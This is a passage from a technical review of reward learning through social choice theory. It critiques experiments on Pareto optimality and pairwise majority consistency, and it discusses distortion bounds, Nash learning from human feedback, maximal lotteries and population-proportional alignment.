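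For the four candidates, the paper reports that setting λ = 30 moves θ to 0.0158, with a total slack of 4.95 and two reversed pairs. The program as written does not give this result. The shortfalls add up to 6.89 at θ = 0.0158 but only 5.10 at θ = −1/62, so the negative weight is optimal for every value of λ. A positive weight reverses fewer pairs, but the two it reverses both involve c₄, whose feature is so far from the others that each pair misses the margin by nearly 2. The integer program does reach two reversed pairs once λ exceeds about 30.5, with θ = 1 and a total slack of 64.

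The total slack stays bounded as λ grows. It is at most η⌊m²/4⌋ plus λη times the number of constrained pairs, and also at most (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋ for any λ, where Δ is the largest distance between the features of two candidates in a constrained pair. The second bound holds because weights between −1 and 1 can put a pair in the wrong order by at most Δ√d, and slacks spaced η + Δ√d apart are enough to correct the order.

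The added penalty is the hinge loss, applied to majority labels with a margin of η. When λ is large, the linear part is therefore close to the result of fitting the hinge loss to majority labels and ignoring slack. If the second program does better than ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, the majority labels may be the reason, and the paper includes no experiment that separates their effect from that of the rest of the program.

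### Results on the Habermas Machine data

The real data come from an experiment by Google DeepMind. According to PrefLib, an online library of voting data, each group of five people gave their opinions on a topic, a language model wrote four statements intended to combine these opinions, and the group members ranked the statements. The dataset has 2,710 such groups.

Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 of them, which gives 2,000 candidates and at most 3,000 pairs. A sentence-embedding model turned each question and statement into 768 features. They fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to the individual votes. They also ran both of their programs with η = 0.00001, setting λ to 10 in the synthetic experiments. To compare the methods, they dropped the slacks and counted how many constrained pairs the linear part put in the wrong order.

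| Method | All constrained pairs reversed | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| First program (slack only) | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Second program (slack and shortfalls) | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The Bradley–Terry model reversed about one pair per question, and the second program reversed about one pair in every 12 questions. The reduction is 16.12 percentage points, or 92% in relative terms, though the paper reports it as 16.12%. The three columns together imply that about a quarter of the constrained pairs were unanimous, so the Bradley–Terry model reversed roughly 17 of about 760 unanimous pairs, and the second program reversed three or four.

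The total slack in the first program was about 0.002. The general bound for 2,000 candidates is 10, but it assumes a single ranking of all of them. Here each question has its own four candidates, and slacks alone could satisfy every constraint with a total of at most 0.02. The slack used was about 10% of that total, so by this measure the linear part accounted for the other 90%.

### What the in-sample figures can show

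Nasipuri and colleagues counted errors on the same constrained pairs that their programs used to choose the weights. They tested no method on questions it had not already seen, although more than 2,200 of the groups were left over. The results therefore show how well each method reproduced preferences it had been given, but not how it would rank new statements. Ranking new statements is the only reason to discard the slacks.

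Cover's method of counting feasible rankings extends to separate questions and implies that a random ranking of four candidates uses up about 1.9 features on average. If the features are in general position, 768 of them are therefore enough to match arbitrary rankings on about 400 questions, even if the rankings are unrelated to the content of the statements. The experiment used 500 questions, so a low error rate on the fitted pairs is weak evidence that the model learned anything general.

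The paper's additional experiments fit this explanation. The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce the number of features and repeated the comparison with 100 and 500 questions. With one feature per question, the second program reversed 14.5% of the pairs for 100 questions and 13.3% for 500. With half a feature per question, the figures were 22.8% and 20.6%. The error rate seems to depend mostly on the number of features per question.

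The same experiments weaken the claim about unanimous preferences. These are the results for 500 questions:

| Features | All pairs: Bradley–Terry | All pairs: second program | Unanimous pairs: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs: second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.71% | 23.48% | 8.34% | 9.26% |
| 200 | 24.40% | 22.12% | 6.70% | 8.44% |
| 250 | 23.91% | 20.60% | 6.29% | 8.04% |
| 500 | 20.50% | 13.31% | 3.34% | 5.07% |
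| 768 | 17.51% | 1.39% | 2.24% | 0.44% |

The second program reversed fewer pairs overall in every setting. But Bradley–Terry fitting reversed fewer unanimous pairs in five of the nine settings on real data, including all those with 150 to 500 features and the one with 100 questions and 100 features. Most of the gaps are between one and two percentage points, about the size of the standard deviations the paper reports, so no single setting is decisive.

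We should expect this pattern because Bradley–Terry fitting uses the vote counts. When two candidates have equal rewards, a 5–0 vote pulls the weights five times as hard as a 3–2 vote with the same feature difference. The second program penalizes violations of both votes equally, so when the features cannot satisfy every constraint, it will sometimes violate a unanimous preference to satisfy two narrow majorities. A developer who cares more about PO could give unanimous pairs a larger λ, and the linear part would then no longer depend only on majorities.

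The Bradley–Terry results may also be worse than they need to be. The researchers limited its weights to between −1 and 1, as in their own programs, and Hollender and Kraiczy showed that such limits can cause violations of PO even with a single voter. They also capped the solver at 100 iterations. With 768 features, it took about 50 minutes, against 12 minutes for the second program, which suggests it was poorly suited to the problem. If it stopped before reaching the optimum, some of the reversed pairs come from incomplete fitting rather than from the Bradley–Terry loss.

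A reversed majority violates PMC only if some linear reward can match every majority. The programs needed some slack on these data, so either no linear reward could satisfy every constraint or the best one had a margin below 0.00001. The table measures disagreement with majorities, which is useful but does not by itself establish a violation of the axiom.

### Synthetic data

The synthetic experiments vary how much voters disagree. Nasipuri and colleagues drew the candidates' features at random and ranked the candidates with a random linear reward. They then generated the voters' rankings from the Mallows model, which scatters rankings around a reference ranking. At a dispersion of 0 every voter submits the reference ranking, and at 1 all rankings are equally likely.

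In the main experiment, 11 voters ranked 50 candidates with 25 features, and the researchers repeated it with 20 random seeds. The second program reversed the fewest pairs at every level of dispersion, both overall and among unanimous pairs. The first program needed the least slack. Linear Bradley–Terry fitting did considerably worse than both, and the gap grew as the voters became more dispersed.

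This pattern is weaker evidence for the new method than it seems, because the method's advantage is largest when rankings are close to random. The majority among 11 voters is then close to a coin toss, and another 11 voters would produce different majorities. A method that matches the first group's majorities more closely is therefore mostly fitting noise. Only a test on new voters or new candidates could show whether any of the advantage carries over.

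With three voters, six candidates and five features, neither program reversed any constrained pair, as the theory predicts when there are d + 1 candidates. In another experiment, with 25 candidates and 10 features, raising λ from 0 to 200 steadily reduced the total shortfall. The number of reversed pairs tended to fall and the slack to rise, but not at every step, because the program penalizes shortfalls rather than reversed pairs.

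### Measurements on neural reward models

The Habermas Machine experiment fitted linear weights to features from a fixed sentence-embedding model. Nobody appears to have published a count of PO or PMC violations for reward models trained from large language models, though several studies come close to this.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model and tested them on 500 held-out examples from each of two datasets. A Bradley–Terry model trained on every annotation in one dataset gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 67% on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and 58% on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Because these averages use the response the model scored higher, whichever one the annotators chose, they measure the model's confidence and cannot show how often it contradicted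 a unanimous vote.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares reward models' scores with human ratings, using 25 labels for each response, and finds that they correlate less well where annotators disagree. This is consistent with the theory, but a correlation across many examples doesn't show which pairs a model puts in the wrong order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* doesn't count axiom violations in its experiments on jokes and sushi either.

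Counting violations of PO would not be difficult. Zhang and colleagues' datasets contain about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each and 12,000 pairs with three to five. A researcher could report how often a reward model reverses the annotators' preference on held-out pairs where they all agreed. Some of these reversals would reflect poor generalisation rather than the voting rule, so the researcher would also need to check the training pairs.

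PMC is harder to test because it concerns whole rankings, so the same people have to judge every pair among at least three responses to a prompt. Both of these datasets compare only two responses at a time. Data such as the Habermas Machine rankings have the right form, with four candidates and five complete rankings for each question. Training a neural reward model on some of those groups and testing it on the rest would show how often it departs from a majority ranking it has never seen.

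## Other standards for judging the same methods

Papers that urge AI developers to learn from social choice theory disagree about how much weight to give axioms. Conitzer and colleagues want the theory to guide whom developers ask, what they ask, and how they combine the answers. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect more accurate feedback, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. Dai and Fleisig treat axioms as one of three ways to evaluate a reward model, along with how well it generalises to new responses and how much satisfaction people lose because the method has only their comparisons to work from. They add that which axioms are desirable depends on the decision being made.

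The two papers also translate elections into reward learning differently. Dai and Fleisig define the voting rule as a function that scores any response from its features, and they treat voters as a sample from a larger population. An axiom must therefore be stated either for only the compared responses and sampled voters, or for all responses and the whole population. Conitzer and colleagues leave open what the candidates are. They could be a few sampled responses, every possible response, or probability distributions over responses, since language models already choose their answers probabilistically. Ge and colleagues note that papers of this kind support their own approach conceptually but contain no technical results.

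### Recovering a true ranking

If annotators share one standard and disagree only by mistake, a good method recovers the true rewards. This standard can conflict with pairwise majority consistency. Suppose 100 people compare a with c and 80 prefer a, while another 100 compare b with c and 60 prefer b. Only three people compare a with b, and two of them prefer b. Pairwise majority consistency then requires the ranking b, a, c. Bradley–Terry fitting instead puts a about 0.87 above b, because the 200 comparisons with c outweigh the three between a and b. If the fitted rewards are right, at least two of three people will wrongly choose b about one time in five. The data are more than 50 times as probable under the fitted rewards as under any rewards that rate b at least as high as a.

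Defenders of PMC can reply that they care about the majority in the population, not the majority among three people. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, most of the population prefers a, so the axiom and the fit agree once there are enough votes. The example is an argument against applying PMC to raw counts from tiny samples.

The noise assumption also becomes easier to test with more data. In the colour example, blue beats red 3–2, blue beats green 3–2 and red beats green 5–0. If a different person cast each of those 15 votes, the votes could plausibly be noisy judgements of a single true quality, and red would be marginally the better guess for the best colour. With 50 votes per pair in the same proportions, the Bradley–Terry model would almost never produce such results, so a developer could no longer defend choosing red on the grounds that it recovers a true reward.

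The verdict also depends on how developers measure accuracy. A common measure is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. On any pair, the best possible result is the majority's share of the vote. A PMC ranking achieves this on every pair, so no other ranking is more accurate when one exists. In the colour example, the majority ranking predicts 73% of individual votes and the Bradley–Terry ranking predicts 67%. The Bradley–Terry ranking does better only on the logistic loss, which also depends on how well the model's confidence matches the votes.

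Accuracy is much less sensitive to PO violations. A model that reverses one unanimous pair in a thousand violates PO but loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Someone who cares about average performance can reasonably call this error minor, especially when a theorist built the dataset to produce it and the reversed gap is as small as 0.04. Defenders of PO can answer that an average doesn't show which pairs the model gets wrong, and that a rare error, such as preferring the answer with the wrong drug dose, can matter a lot.

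### Average satisfaction

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judge methods by how satisfied users are on average. Each user has a satisfaction u(x) between 0 and 1 with each response x. Choices are noisy, so a user prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). The number k, the same for everyone, measures how reliably a difference in satisfaction determines the choice. In the basic setting, each user makes one comparison.

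The distortion of a method is the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve, divided by the average the method achieves. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over all populations and assume unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means users may get, on average, a third of the satisfaction they could have had.

They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

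(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)),

which is about 2.5 when k is 5. The reason is that very different populations can produce the same votes. Suppose there are many responses, one of them special. About 80% of users get 0.1 from every ordinary response and 0 from the special one, while 20% get 1 from the special response and 0 from the rest. At k = 5, the larger group chooses an ordinary response over the special one only 62% of the time, because it barely cares, while the smaller group almost always chooses the special one. The overall vote is 50–50. Two ordinary responses also split the vote evenly, so the votes don't reveal which response is special. Any method will usually pick an ordinary one, with an average satisfaction of 0.08 instead of 0.20. As the larger group's satisfaction shrinks towards zero and the group grows to keep the votes tied, the ratio rises to the bound.

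Noise in people's choices improves the bound. When k is small, the probability of a choice is almost linear in the difference in satisfaction, so vote shares reflect average satisfaction and the bound approaches 1. If people always chose the response they preferred, however slight the preference, the worst case would grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses.

Gölz and colleagues obtain bounds when k is large. Nash learning, an alternative to reward models, trains the policy directly on pairwise preferences.

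| Method | Policy can give any response | Policy must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with Bradley–Terry rewards | Between about k and a multiple of k² | At least exponential in k |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About k/2 | About k/2 |

If the developer chooses the two responses in a comparison together instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed k.

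Staying close to the starting model can hurt RLHF, as an example with k = 10 shows. Half the users get a satisfaction of 1 from response z, 0.5 from x and 0 from y. The other half get 0 from x and z, and 0.005 from y. The first group almost always prefers z to either of the others, so comparisons with z barely show that this group likes x much more than y. The second group's slight preference for y outweighs that small difference, and y wins 25.6% of votes against z compared with 25.3% for x. If z makes up 99% of the responses drawn for comparison and x and y half a percent each, y gets a higher reward than x. If the starting model also never produces z, a strongly optimised policy gives y, and average satisfaction is 0.0025 instead of the 0.25 that x would give. Nash learning compares only the policies the developer allows, so it compares x with y directly, and x wins 74% of the vote. The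 example matters most to developers who train on comparisons of responses from a different model.

Welfare and PO rarely conflict. If every user gets more utility from a than from b, average utility is also higher for a. John Harsanyi proved a partial converse in 1955. If society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is, its preferences must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to justify maximising such a sum.

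Maximizing welfare can conflict with PMC. If the example above is reduced to one special and one ordinary response, and the mild majority is increased to 82%, the ordinary response wins 51% of the votes. PMC then requires it to score higher, although the special response gives more than twice the average satisfaction. The votes would be the same if everyone slightly preferred the ordinary response, so a method that uses only the votes cannot distinguish the two cases. The bounds also weaken the case for preferring the Borda rule because it seems to measure intensity. In this model, when k is large, Borda's worst case is at least about twice as bad as that of Nash learning, which always follows the majority when one response beats all the others.

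The result concerns the worst-case population, so it does not show how much satisfaction a typical reward model loses. When each user gives two or more answers, Gölz and colleagues prove the k/2 limit only for rules, including Borda and Nash learning, that meet a relaxed version of the Condorcet loser criterion, a standard voting axiom. The limit may not apply to other rules in that setting.

### What the trained policy does

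Halpern and colleagues point out that developers ultimately judge a model by its answers, and that a reward model with good properties need not produce a policy with the same properties. The starting model's tendencies can outweigh a small difference in reward. Under strong optimisation, by contrast, the policy ends up giving only the top response, so although pairwise majority consistency may fix the order of all 36 pairs among nine responses, the order of the last eight makes no difference.

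The axioms also give little guidance about the top response when majorities cycle. In the 23-voter example, no preference is unanimous and no PMC ranking exists, so a rule that ranks a first satisfies both axioms. A strongly optimised policy would then always give a, although 15 of the 23 voters prefer c to a.

Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Google DeepMind researchers, has no reward model. A neural network estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another, and two policies then compete, each trying to produce the response that people prefer. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, at which neither policy can do better by changing its answers. In symbols, the method chooses the policy π that maximises its worst result against any rival π′:

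max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′).

With a fixed list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over the responses that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries as a voting rule in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in the 1980s.

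In the 23-voter cycle, a beats b by 1 vote, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 7. In a cycle of three, the lottery gives each candidate a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so b gets 7/11, a gets 3/11 and c, the Borda winner, gets 1/11. The lottery breaks even against every candidate. Against b, for example, a wins by 1 vote with weight 3 and c loses by 3 votes with weight 1.

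The lottery retains several majority properties:

- **Condorcet consistency.** If one response beats all the others, the lottery always gives it. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, Nash learning settles on a single response only in this case, and otherwise uses at least three.
- **A version for groups.** Suppose that every response in some group beats every response outside it. The lottery then gives only members of the group, because moving any outside probability into the group would produce a distribution that beats the original.
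- **Respect for unanimity.** If everyone prefers a to b, the lottery never gives b, since a does at least as well as b against every other response and beats b itself.

Exact duplicates of a response don't affect the result either, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can.

The lottery violates monotonicity, which Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies. If one of the four voters who rank a, c, b moves b above c, b beats c by 5 votes instead of 3, and the probabilities become 7/13 for b, 5/13 for a and 1/13 for c. The extra support for b reduces its probability from 64% to 54% and mainly benefits a.

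Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea by training a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. With the five-voter colour profile, RLHF produced a policy that almost always answered red, while a Nash-style method almost always answered blue, the majority's choice. With a three-way cycle, the Nash-style policy gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF gave a single colour every time. The test confirms that training can reach the predicted results when there are only three possible answers. For open-ended text, Nash learning can only approach the equilibrium, by training a policy against its own earlier versions. Rawat cautions that some of these links between voting theory and training methods are not yet settled practice.

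Defenders of the axioms can reasonably reply to the cycle example that nobody claims PO and PMC are enough on their own, and that a reward model does not have to be optimised until only one response remains. In the 23-voter case, Bradley–Terry rewards with β = 1 and an even starting policy give c 37% of the time, b 35% and a 28%. The developer's choice of β determines how much variety survives, whereas Nash learning derives the mixture from the votes. But when one response beats every other by 51% to 49%, unpenalised Nash learning always gives that response, so it does not protect minorities in general.

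### Giving each group its share

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from a near-tie. If slightly more than half of people prefer one of two answers, fully optimised RLHF and Nash learning both give that answer every time, so a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the policy completely. Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Their axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires the ratio of that probability to that share to stay above some positive level α, which may depend on the profile. RLHF and Nash learning fail for every α because they can give a popular response zero probability.

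Kim and colleagues also want to limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In the colour example, two voters rank red, green, blue. If they actually preferred blue to green, an honest ranking would give blue 8 pairwise votes to red's 7, and Bradley–Terry fitting would put blue first. By placing blue last, they make red the winner, and 40% of the voters get their favourite all the time. Kim and colleagues cap the probability that such a group can secure for its favourite. The cap rises with the group's size and reaches 1 only if the group includes every voter.

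Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and gives that voter's favourite response, satisfies both requirements. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, when utilities are linear in known features, nobody gains by lying to this mechanism, and that one model can reproduce its average effect on people. They also maximise welfare subject to a limit on how much any person or group is harmed, which protects minorities without matching their exact share.

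Pairwise votes alone don't always contain enough information to run random dictatorship. If half the voters rank a, b, c and half rank c, b, a, every pair splits evenly and nobody puts b first. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank b, a, c and half rank c, a, b, but then half the voters put b first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out the set of all first-choice shares that could have produced the votes and choose a policy close to that set. Sometimes only one possibility fits the votes. In the colour example, blue can be the favourite of at most 60% of people, because only 60% prefer it to red. Red's limit is 40% and green's is zero. These limits add up to 100%, so they must be the actual shares.

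Exact proportionality can conflict with PMC. In the seven-voter profile on which leximax plurality violates PMC, three voters rank x first and four rank it last, and the majority ranking is y, z, x. A proportional policy outputs x 43% of the time, more often than y or z.

Defenders of PMC can point out that it is compatible with the weaker form of the proportionality axiom. For example, rewards of 0.4 for y, 0.2 for z and 0 for x respect every majority, and with β = 1 and a uniform starting policy, x still gets 27%, about 0.63 of its proportional share. They can also question whether first choices deserve a guaranteed share. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their axiom ignores the rest of each ranking. If 5% of annotators prefer a dangerous answer, or a false one they believe is true, exact proportionality gives that answer to 5% of users. The standard is much better suited to prompts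 on which reasonable people want different things than to questions of fact or safety.

Giving people different models can also reduce conflict. *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, a 2023 paper that applies classic impossibility theorems to RLHF, supports this with a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose one person ranks c, a, b and another ranks a, b, c. Both prefer a to b, so PO puts a above b. If the first person has the right to decide between a and c, c goes above a. If the second has the right to decide between b and c, b goes above c. No ranking can satisfy all three requirements. A single shared model therefore cannot always respect unanimous preferences while letting each of two people decide even one private matter. Personalised models avoid the problem for matters that affect only the user, but Halpern and colleagues warn that they may narrow what people read and reinforce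 their existing views.
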